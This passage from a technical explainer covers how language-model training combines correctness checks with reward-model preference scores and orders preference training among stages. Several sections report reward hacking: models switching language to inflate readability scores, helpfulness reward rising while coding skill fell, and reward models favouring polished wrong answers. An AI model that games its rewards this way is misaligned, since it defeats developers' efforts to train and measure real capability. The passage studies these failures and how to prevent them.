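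A response can resemble human work without being helpful, and the discriminator can rely on trivial features to judge the resemblance. When given whole stories, it relied mainly on their length, and training was unstable until Damani and colleagues gave it Gemini-written summaries of plot, style and tone. Unlike training with a reward model, the method also needs an example response for every training prompt. The bug-fixing run used 22,000 human repairs, and the story run used 25,000 human stories.

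## Combining a correctness check and a preference score in one update

In their mixed runs, Yin and colleagues scored responses to math prompts with a verifier and responses to chat prompts with a reward model, so no response received both scores. Many requests call for both kinds of scoring. A student asking for help with a physics problem wants the right answer and an explanation they can follow, and a programmer wants code that passes its tests and is easy to read. GRPO uses a single advantage for each rollout, so the developer has to decide how to combine the two scores. If they choose carelessly, a wrong answer can outrank a correct one because of its higher preference score.

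Developers use four main designs. They route each prompt to one kind of reward, add the two scores, normalize each score before adding, or count the preference score only when the check passes. In the formulas below, $v_i$ is the verifier's score for rollout $i$, either 1 or 0, and $p_i$ is the reward model's score.

In this invented example, a policy answers the physics question four times. One answer is right but curt, one is right and clear, one is wrong but polished, and one is wrong and plain. The table shows each answer's two scores and its advantage under each design, calculated with the GRPO formula using the standard deviation over all four rollouts.

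| | Right, curt | Right, clear | Wrong, polished | Wrong, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference score | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Routed to the verifier | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Routed to the reward model | −1.10 | −0.08 | 1.61 | −0.42 |
| Plain addition | −0.90 | 0.30 | 1.51 | −0.90 |
| Addition, preference score divided by 20 | 0.91 | 1.07 | −0.83 | −1.15 |
| Each score normalized, then added | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −1.42 |
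| Preference counts only after a pass | 0.74 | 1.23 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

### Routing each prompt to one reward

Routing chooses the reward by the type of prompt:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if the prompt has a reliable check} \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

DeepSeek routed prompts this way in a later stage of R1's training. *StructVRM* (2025), a method for training models that reason about images and text, routes questions between two kinds of correctness check. It uses an exact-match rule to score multiple-choice and similar questions, and a trained model to score answers that can be partly right or worded in many ways.

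GRPO suits routing because it only compares rollouts that have the same kind of score, so the two rewards can have different scales. PPO doesn't make this comparison, which is a reason to rescale the reward model's scores. Yin and colleagues divided them by 20.

The balance between the two rewards can differ from the one the developer chose, because a group of answers produces no update when the verifier gives them all the same score. If this happens in 44% of the verifier's groups, as in Bay and Yearick's calculation, splitting the prompts evenly between the verifier and the reward model gives the reward model about 64% of the updates.

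Routing also scores each response for either correctness or preference, but not both. If the physics question goes to the verifier, the curt answer and the clear one get the same advantage. If it goes to the reward model, the polished wrong answer gets an advantage of 1.61 and both right answers get negative ones. A developer who routes prompts relies on the policy to transfer clarity from chat to physics and accuracy from physics to chat.

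### Adding the two scores

The simplest way to use both scores on one response is to add them, with a weight $\lambda$ on the preference score:

$$r_i = v_i + \lambda p_i$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the totals in the example are 0, 1.5, 3 and 0, so the polished wrong answer scores highest and the curt right answer ties with the plain wrong one. A right answer outscores a wrong one only if $\lambda$ times the wrong answer's lead in reward model score is less than 1. The largest lead in this example is 4 points, so any $\lambda$ below 0.25 ranks both right answers above both wrong ones.

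Plain addition goes wrong because the preference scores vary more than the checks. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the correlation between a reward and the advantage depends on the reward's spread. For the check and plain addition, it is

$$\text{corr}(v, A) = \frac{s_v^2 + \text{cov}(v,p)}{s_v \, s}$$

where $s_v$ is the standard deviation of the checks and $s$ is that of the totals. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the checks in the example and 1.47 for the preference scores. The advantages have a correlation of 0.95 with the preference scores and −0.30 with correctness, so on this prompt the update favours wrong answers.

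Ichihara and colleagues saw this effect when they trained small models to translate English into Chinese, using automatic scores for accuracy and readability as the two rewards. Readability scores varied more, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to raise them by often writing in a language other than Chinese. The share of such outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. Adding a large penalty for them cut the share to 1.2%, so a better reward can also fix this particular exploit.

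Even with a small $\lambda$, the reward model alone determines the advantages when every rollout for a prompt gets the same correctness score. If all four rollouts had passed, the check would add 1 to every total, GRPO would remove that 1 by subtracting the group mean, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel $\lambda$. The policy can therefore learn from prompts that would give no training signal with the verifier alone. But when every rollout fails, the update favours the wrong answer with the highest reward-model score.

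AutoRule, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, adds scores on ordinary chat prompts. To build it, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, had DeepSeek-R1 explain the preferred choice in 256 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences. The same model then extracted rules from its explanations and merged duplicates. During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct decided whether each response satisfied each rule. If $q_i$ is the share of rules that response $i$ satisfies, the reward before the KL penalty is

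$$r_i = 10\,q_i - 7.5 + p_i$$

The factor of 10 brings the rule score to the scale of the reward model's score, so satisfying 80% of the rules instead of 70% adds one point. Subtracting 7.5 doesn't change the advantages because it lowers every total equally. A language model decides whether each rule is satisfied, so the rule score is not strictly a verifiable reward. When Wang and Xiong repeated the same decisions 100 times, about 84% of the decisions on an average rule agreed with the majority.

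Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B with GRPO, using a reward model that was also trained on UltraFeedback. Adding the rule score raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 21.6. The best baseline without rules, which they had tuned to control length, scored 16.8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate against the model before reinforcement learning rose only from 75.9% to 77.2%. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from brevity, because the instructions for checking the rules counted a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise.

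For MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, Wang and Xiong extracted the rules from human experts' preferences on half of the questions. On the other half, the average score from a GPT-4 judge rose from 7.68 to 7.85 out of 10, with all of the gain in the second turn. In AutoRule both terms measure how good a chat response is, so adding them doesn't carry the physics example's risk of sacrificing correctness for popularity.

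### Normalizing each score before adding

Instead of searching for the right $\lambda$, a developer can give both scores the same spread within each group:

$$A_i = w_v\,\frac{v_i - \mu_v}{s_v} + w_p\,\frac{p_i - \mu_p}{s_p}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each score over the prompt's rollouts, and a score that is the same for every rollout contributes zero. MO-GRPO uses this formula with equal weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) proposes the same formula and also rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

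Ichihara and colleagues object to plain addition because the reward with the larger spread dominates, while Liu and colleagues object because it erases distinctions. Suppose there are two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one case, the first rollout passes both checks and the second passes neither. In the other, the first passes only one check and the second again passes neither. If the rewards are added first, GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. If each reward is normalized separately before adding, the advantages are +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second. Preference scores take so many values that exact ties are rare, so unequal spread matters more than erased distinctions when one of the rewards comes from a reward model.

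Separate normalization gives the check and the preference score the same correlation with the advantage, 0.45 in the example. That improves on −0.30, but the polished wrong answer still gets a higher advantage than the curt right one (0.61 versus −0.10) because equal influence doesn't put correctness first. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a poor choice when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable.

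Lowering the preference weight can restore the order. In the example, with $w_v = 1$, any $w_p$ below 0.74 ranks both right answers on top. For a group of $G$ rollouts, a weight below $\sqrt{2/G}$ guarantees that every pass scores higher than every failure. This holds because normalized checks differ by at least 2 between a pass and a failure, while normalized preference scores differ by at most $\sqrt{2G}$. This limit on $w_p$ is 0.71 for four rollouts, 0.5 for eight and 0.35 for sixteen.

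Another weakness appears when the preference scores are almost equal. Suppose, in a second invented case, that two right answers score 0.49 and two wrong ones score 0.51. With equal weights, the normalized scores cancel exactly, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt even though the verifier separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Adding the raw scores would have produced advantages very close to those from the verifier alone. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the noise in the update.

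#### Experiments with separate normalization

The closest test of combining a correctness check with a preference score comes from image generation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with a pass-or-fail checklist for faithfulness to the prompt and with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score. Training on both with GDPO raised both scores, and it raised faithfulness more than training on the checklist alone did.

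In the translation experiment, MO-GRPO reduced the share of outputs in the wrong language to 5.6%. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for plain addition. With a penalty for other languages, MO-GRPO scored 74.0% and plain addition 71.5%, so most of the advantage of separate normalization came from preventing the model from exploiting the reward by writing in the wrong language.

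Ichihara and colleagues also paired a reward model for chat with a rule that favoured responses close to a reference length. Simply adding the two rewards raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO avoided that drop but left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. They consider this the right result when two rewards conflict, but it is not the gain that a developer seeking more helpful responses would want.

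Liu and colleagues tested GDPO only with rewards that a program can compute. On a tool-use task, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call the right functions in the right format. Average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with plain addition, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with plain addition. *Two is better than one* (2026) used two rewards derived from the model's own outputs and changed only whether they were normalized before or after being added. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalized separately but gradually fell with plain addition.

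Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *DVAO*, where they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and one for short responses. Average accuracy was 39.0% with plain addition but only 13.4% with GDPO, where the model learned to keep responses short at the expense of solving problems. Separate normalization without GDPO's batch-wide step reached 38.8%, so that step, or the way it interacted with their settings, probably caused the failure. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that training sometimes failed without the step. On tool use, Jiang and colleagues found GDPO slightly more accurate than plain addition.

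Their own method, DVAO, weights each normalized score by its standard deviation within the group. This undoes most of the normalization. With equal weights, the formula simplifies to

$$A_i = \frac{(v_i - \mu_v) + (p_i - \mu_p)}{s_v + s_p}$$

DVAO uses the same numerator as plain addition, so it ranks the rollouts in the same order, but its update shrinks when the two rewards disagree. In the physics example, the advantages are −0.57, 0.19, 0.95 and −0.57, and the polished wrong answer still gets the highest one. DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy in the mathematics experiment, which suggests that smaller updates on conflicting prompts help, but it does not protect against a reward model that prefers wrong answers.

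SA-MRPO, another successor, reduces a reward's weight as the policy approaches that reward's maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of its range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. The method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on math benchmarks, most of them based on a single training run each. The other rewards in those comparisons were for length and format, which the policy learns quickly, so the discount shifted weight to correctness. With a preference reward, it could shift weight away from correctness. If the policy passed 90% of its checks and its preference scores averaged half their maximum, $\gamma = 1$ would give the preference score five times the weight of the check, assuming equal starting weights.

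*GOPO* (2026) discards the size of the preference scores and assigns evenly spaced advantages by rank, from 2 for the best rollout to −2 for the worst. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. That claim is too strong for a Bradley–Terry model, in which the size of the gap between two scores is also meaningful. Ranking stops one extreme score from dominating a group, but it also separates neighboring rollouts by the same advantage however close their scores are.

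### Counting the preference score only after a pass

Reward weights that rank the rollouts in a group correctly may still fail to set priorities during training. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. This is probably because length is the only reward that varies on hard problems, where every rollout is wrong, so the policy is optimized for length whatever the weight.

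A pass-first design removes this incentive by making the second reward depend on the check. Applied to preferences, it becomes

$$r_i = v_i\,\big(1 + g(p_i)\big)$$

where $g$ converts the preference score into a number that is never negative. This condition is important. If the curt right answer in the example kept its raw score of −1, its total would be $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as for a wrong answer, and a score of −2 would put it below one. The last row of the first table uses the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns −1 and 0.5 into 0.27 and 0.62. Both right answers then have positive advantages, the clear one has the larger, and being polished gains the wrong answer nothing.

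Liu and colleagues applied the idea to length by giving the length reward only to correct answers. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the untrained model. The share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the untrained model's 85.6%. With plain addition instead of GDPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of responses were too long. Both the reward design and the normalization method therefore affected the results.

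Other developers have used the same structure with different second rewards. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), which trains models on questions about agriculture, law and medicine, gives a graded reward for reasoning only if the final answer is correct. Damani and colleagues use their discriminator in the same way. A multiplier can also enforce a safety limit.

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from differences among failures. A solution with one slip in the last line gets the same zero reward as nonsense, and a prompt on which every rollout fails produces no update. Verifier errors also do more harm, because a correct answer rejected for its unexpected form loses both its reward for correctness and any reward for clarity. On prompts where every rollout passes, the preference score is again the only signal, and it applies at full strength.

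### HERO

HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization) is designed to keep correctness the priority while still using a reward model's information about failures. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues developed it at Meta for mathematics and described it in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2026). It computes the reward in three steps.

The verifier first divides the rollouts for a prompt into those that passed and those that failed. The training program then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set, so that the lowest score in a set lands at the bottom of a narrow band and the highest at the top:

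$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, u_i & \text{if } v_i = 0 \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta\, u_i & \text{if } v_i = 1 \end{cases} \qquad u_i = \frac{p_i - \min p}{\max p - \min p}$$

The minimum and maximum are those of the set containing rollout $i$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, which Tao and colleagues used for problems with easily checked answers, failures score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes between 0.95 and 1.05. In the physics example, the curt correct answer scores 0.95, the clear correct answer 1.05, the polished wrong answer 0.05 and the plain wrong answer −0.05. Their advantages, in the same order, are 0.90, 1.09, −0.90 and −1.09, so the polished wrong answer still ranks below both correct ones.

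In the third step, HERO gives more weight to prompts whose rollouts vary widely in preference score. If $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of those scores and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average over training, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar\sigma)}}$$

The constant $k$ sets how sharply the weight $w$ rises from $w_{\min}$ (about one half) to $w_{\max}$ (2 or 3 in the published settings). The published formula multiplies the reward by $w$, and all rollouts for a prompt share the same weight, so GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel it. The weight can have an effect only if the program skips that division or applies the weight afterwards.

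Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. They tested it on two sets of problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer. The table gives the average accuracy on the two sets for each kind of training problem. The fine-tuned model scored 47.1 before reinforcement learning.

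| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

The gain was much smaller when all the training problems were hard to verify. Tao and colleagues explain that the verifier then rarely accepts an answer, leaving few confirmed passes to anchor the scores. On four benchmarks with easily checked answers, training on easy-to-verify problems gave averages of 62.0 with HERO, 58.3 with the verifier and 56.4 with the reward model.

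Simply adding the two scores brought almost no benefit. Tao and colleagues tried three weights and reached at most 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard test sets, compared with 61.0 for the verifier alone and 73.2 for HERO. Giving extra weight to varied prompts accounted for 3.8 points of HERO's score, or about ten of the set's 250 problems.

Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. Without bands for either, the model scored 62.2 on HardVerify-Math. Adding bands for passes alone raised the score to 65.2, and adding them for failures alone raised it to 68.4. A pass-first design loses the ranking among failures. However, some responses marked as failures were correct. In a test on 750 responses to these problems, one common verifier accepted only 39% of correct answers and a better one accepted 68%. The reward model, at a low threshold, accepted 92% of correct answers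 but also 46% of wrong ones, so it is useful for ranking but unsafe as the only judge.

Some of HERO's advantage may therefore come from correcting the verifier's mistakes. When Tao and colleagues replaced the rule with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to act as a verifier, the average on the hard sets rose from 57.1 to 62.5 without any preference score. That gain is more than half the size of HERO's.

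These results are for mathematics and don't measure helpfulness. The reward model, AceMath-RM-7B, was trained on answers that a program could check, and nobody judged whether the solutions were clear or useful. HERO shows how to combine a rule with a graded score, but a reward model trained on human preferences could behave differently. If every rollout fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up the small score differences within the narrow band, and the reward model alone determines the update. AceMath usually ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, but a model trained on human preferences may favour a polished wrong answer.

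### Matching the design to the prompt

None of these studies compares all four designs on the same prompts with a verifier and a reward model trained on human preferences, so the choice depends partly on the arithmetic of combining the rewards. If an open-ended prompt has no correctness check, the only option is to route it to a reward model. Routing is also a sensible default for a dataset that mixes such prompts with math and code, because the rewards then don't need rescaling for GRPO and the reward model's score cannot override the verifier's result.

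If a prompt has a reliable check and a wrong answer is worthless, as with a physics problem or a program, a pass-first reward is the safest way to also train for clarity or readability. It works best when the policy passes fairly often. When most rollouts fail, or the verifier rejects many correct answers, HERO's bands recover some of the lost signal, provided that the reward model can judge answers in that subject. Replacing the verifier with a more accurate one may give much of the same benefit.

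A pass-first reward is a poor fit for an open request with a checkable constraint. If someone asks for a recipe without commas, it ranks a useless reply with no commas above an excellent recipe with one. If the two scores are instead added with a tuned weight, or normalized separately, a large difference in quality can outweigh a minor violation of the constraint. Both methods also work for combining several graded qualities of similar importance, such as tone and concision. Plain addition is adequate when the scores have similar spreads, and separate normalization is more useful when the spreads differ or change during training.

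## Where preference training goes in the training sequence

Developers usually train a model in stages rather than with one mixture of rewards throughout. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced, and developers have to decide where in the sequence to put preference training.

The order matters because every stage changes the same parameters, so a later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one. Pyatkin and colleagues found that verifier training made a preference-trained model worse at conversation, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that preference training made a model worse at following simple instructions.

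Bai and colleagues found that a preference reward also becomes less reliable the longer a policy trains on it. A sound verifier stays reliable because the right answer to a math problem does not change during training.

### DeepSeek-R1's second stage

DeepSeek limited the preference reward to a short period at the end of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model, R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its output was hard to read, its reasoning mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

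To fix these faults, DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned its base model on thousands of examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, which human annotators and a language model had rewritten in a conversational style. It then ran a first stage of reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The resulting model wrote solutions to many problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 of these solutions, together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. The second stage of reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned model.

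This second stage used rules for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. DeepSeek wrote the reward for a batch as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$R_{\text{reasoning}}$ applies to problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. It adds a score for a correct answer and a score for the required format, weighted equally. $R_{\text{general}}$ applies to everything else and adds a reward model's score to the format score. Each prompt is either a reasoning problem or a general request, so the formula routes it to one of these two rewards, even though it is written as a sum. $R_{\text{language}}$ applies to both kinds of prompt and equals the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this term kept the language consistent and left mathematics performance about the same,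 but slightly lowered coding performance.

For general prompts, a helpfulness reward model scored responses to prompts from a helpfulness dataset, and a safety reward model scored responses to prompts from a safety dataset.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on AI feedback rather than human judgement. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, received a question with two responses, wrote its own answer, and then compared the two responses for helpfulness, relevance and concision on a five-step scale. It judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, because an AI judge can favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. This left 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek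 trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. The paper does not say whether people or a model labelled them.

The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer, because harmful content can appear in either.

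The second stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added the general prompts and their reward models only for the last 400 because it had found that longer training on a preference reward can lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues plot a case in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They attribute the fall to reward hacking.

The KL penalty was probably too weak to prevent this. Its coefficient in the first stage was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the frozen copy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the policy could keep moving away from its starting point. The second stage kept most of these settings, so the main safeguard was keeping preference training short.

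### What the final stage changed

The table compares R1's checkpoints. Dev1 is the model after the first round of fine-tuning, Dev2 after reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and Dev3 after the second round of fine-tuning. On the two chat benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo judged only the final answers.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
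| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Over the final stage, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7. The largest loss on any of the 21 benchmarks DeepSeek reported was 3.2 points, on factual questions in Chinese.

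These gains cannot all be credited to preference training. The stage began with 1,300 steps of training on rule-based rewards, and the 283-point gain in Codeforces rating suggests that those steps had a large effect. DeepSeek added the general prompts and the reward models at the same time, so their benefits cannot be separated. It published scores for the start and end of the stage but not for step 1,300, when preference training began.

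The earlier checkpoints suggest that preference feedback caused most of the chat gains. Between Dev1 and Dev2, training with rule-based rewards alone raised AIME by 15 points but AlpacaEval 2 by only 5.7, and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. More training of the same kind is unlikely to have raised both chat scores as much as they later rose.

It is less clear how much of the gain people would notice. DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs for the helpfulness reward model using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks on which R1 then improved most, so the reward model and the benchmark probably favour similar responses. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, R1 shared first place a week after its release, once the ranking was adjusted for style. But those votes compare R1 with other companies' models, not with Dev3, so they do not measure the effect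 of the final stage.

### Preferences before verifiers

Tülu 3 applied preference training before its final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each stored pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or new rollouts. GPT-4o had rated the responses to determine which one was preferred.

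The same order was still in use in late 2026. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a short DPO run followed by three runs of reinforcement learning, with rounds of fine-tuning in between. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes last because it is the slowest and most fragile stage and can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows. The guide adds that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning, which improves taste more than correctness.

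The most detailed evidence for starting with preferences comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in five stages of reinforcement learning. Preferences came first, then instructions with checkable constraints, mathematics, contest programming, and repairs to real software. The preference reward came from a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 pairs of answers. More than half of the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of human judgements. NVIDIA constructed the rest by giving a stronger model a slightly off-topic version of a prompt and treating its answer as worse than a weaker model's answer to the real prompt.

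The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning first. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to Arena-Hard. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems. The IFEval scores are for answers without reasoning.

| After training on | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
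| Preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Constraints | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Contest programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

The preference stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, although NVIDIA had removed math and contest programming prompts from that stage. The four later stages together added only 3.9 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from the preference stage to shorter reasoning. After fine-tuning, small and medium-sized models tended to produce overly long reasoning, and 15% to 20% of their AIME answers were still unfinished at 32,000 tokens. During preference training, NVIDIA capped responses at 12,000 tokens and had the reward model score unfinished responses as they were, usually giving them low scores.

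Much of the improvement in reasoning may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers, which also explained many of the gains in Yin and colleagues' experiments. A simple penalty for unfinished answers might have produced part of the improvement without any preference judgements.

#### Losses and repairs between stages

Preference training lowered the IFEval score from 70.8 to 50.1. NVIDIA says this happened because the training prompts resembled those in IFEval and the reward model favoured qualities that conflict with strict constraints. Preference training came first, so the next stage, which used a verifier for such constraints, could reverse the drop, and it raised the score to 90.4.

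In early experiments, the constraint stage lowered Arena-Hard scores when the verifier checked only the constraints. NVIDIA limited the loss in two ways. For the model in the table, it ran the constraint stage only on answers without reasoning. For models that always reason, it normalized the reward model's scores within each group, then used a pass-first reward with the logistic function. A passing response with an average preference score earns 1.5, and one a standard deviation above average earns 1.73. With these precautions, the three models lost between 2.1 and 3.6 points on Arena-Hard during the constraint stage. The model in the table finished with 17.9 of the 20.1 points it had gained from preferences.

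Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning does. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a new subject, the data contains no examples of the old one unless the developer adds them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so old behaviors keep appearing and persist if they are still rewarded. The rewards also overlap, because accurate and concise answers score well in almost every stage. The one exception in this argument is when two rewards conflict on similar prompts, which fits the drop in IFEval scores.

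NVIDIA tried other orders but did not publish scores for them. Running the constraint stage before preference training gave "much worse results". An early version of the pipeline put mathematics and code before preference training. NVIDIA changed this order after finding that math training started from a stronger model and needed fewer steps when preference training came first.

#### How long a preference reward lasts

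There is no fixed number of steps after which a preference reward fails. NVIDIA's preference stage ran for about 800 steps, twice as long as DeepSeek's, with no KL penalty. At 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, it generated about 820,000 responses. DeepSeek's last 400 steps generated about 205,000 if DeepSeek kept the first stage's batch size, and only some of those answered general prompts.

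The quality of the reward model strongly affects training stability. In separate experiments, NVIDIA trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of similar size. With a KL penalty but no other precautions, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 350. Giving every response equal weight in the loss, regardless of length, moved this to step 550. Squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1 moved it to step 950. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures.

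The small reward model also encouraged longer answers, and the policy's Arena-Hard score fell considerably when style control was applied. A policy trained against the large reward model had a more stable response length and scored about three points higher on AIME 2025.

For preference training, NVIDIA used only prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar ones often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped by 2% in an early run that left math prompts in this stage.

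### Preferences after verifiers

At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (*Rufus-Air*, 2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages: fine-tuning, reasoning, code, instruction following, three stages of tool use and finally preferences. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily the policy could exploit each reward. They expected the most hacking from the preference reward, so they ran it last to shorten the time the policy had to exploit it. The instruction-following stage ran early even though it relied on an AI judge with a rubric. The policy already came close to meeting the judge's standard, which left little room for exploitation, and the researchers saw no serious hacking in that stage.

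This reason is weaker than it appears, because a preference stage of 400 steps exposes the policy to the reward model for 400 steps wherever it comes in the sequence. Putting the stage last prevents later training from eroding the chat gains, but it also prevents later training with a verifier from repairing any damage the stage does. The reason applies better to DeepSeek, which added preferences partway through a stage, so starting later did mean fewer steps with the reward model.

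Amazon's other precautions were probably more important. It released a checkpoint from iteration 29 of the preference stage, and it reduced the reward for overlong responses. It also chose the prompts by trial and error. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, from the same series that Yin and colleagues used, and Amazon collected no new human labels. Chang and colleagues considered three public datasets of human preferences as sources of prompts:

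- HelpSteer3 has varied and complex requests. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic released with the work of Bai and colleagues, damaged coding and instruction following when Amazon used all its prompts. After Amazon removed faulty examples, it became the source for the final run, with 75,815 prompts.
- Arena Human Preference has much longer responses than the other two. Amazon did not use it in the final run.

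Prompts about tool use or complicated instructions did not work either, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met all the requirements. The final run used only the prompts from HH-RLHF, without the human choices attached to them, and all rewards came from the Skywork model.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the preference stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2's difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. The AIME 2025 score stayed at 90.0, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.8, and IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7. A brief preference stage at the end can improve conversation with little loss in reasoning. But GLM-4.5-Air, another company's model built on the same base, had a higher win rate on creative writing, at 60.3%.

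Some earlier gains shrank. On Seal-0, a set of questions on which web searches return conflicting results, the score fell from 54.0 to 51.4 during the preference stage. On SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6 at the end, two stages later. These differences are small and may be noise. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their order does not protect earlier gains, so they compared each stage with the checkpoint it started from. But their table of stages mostly covers the benchmarks each stage was meant to improve, so a loss on other benchmarks could go unnoticed until the final evaluation.

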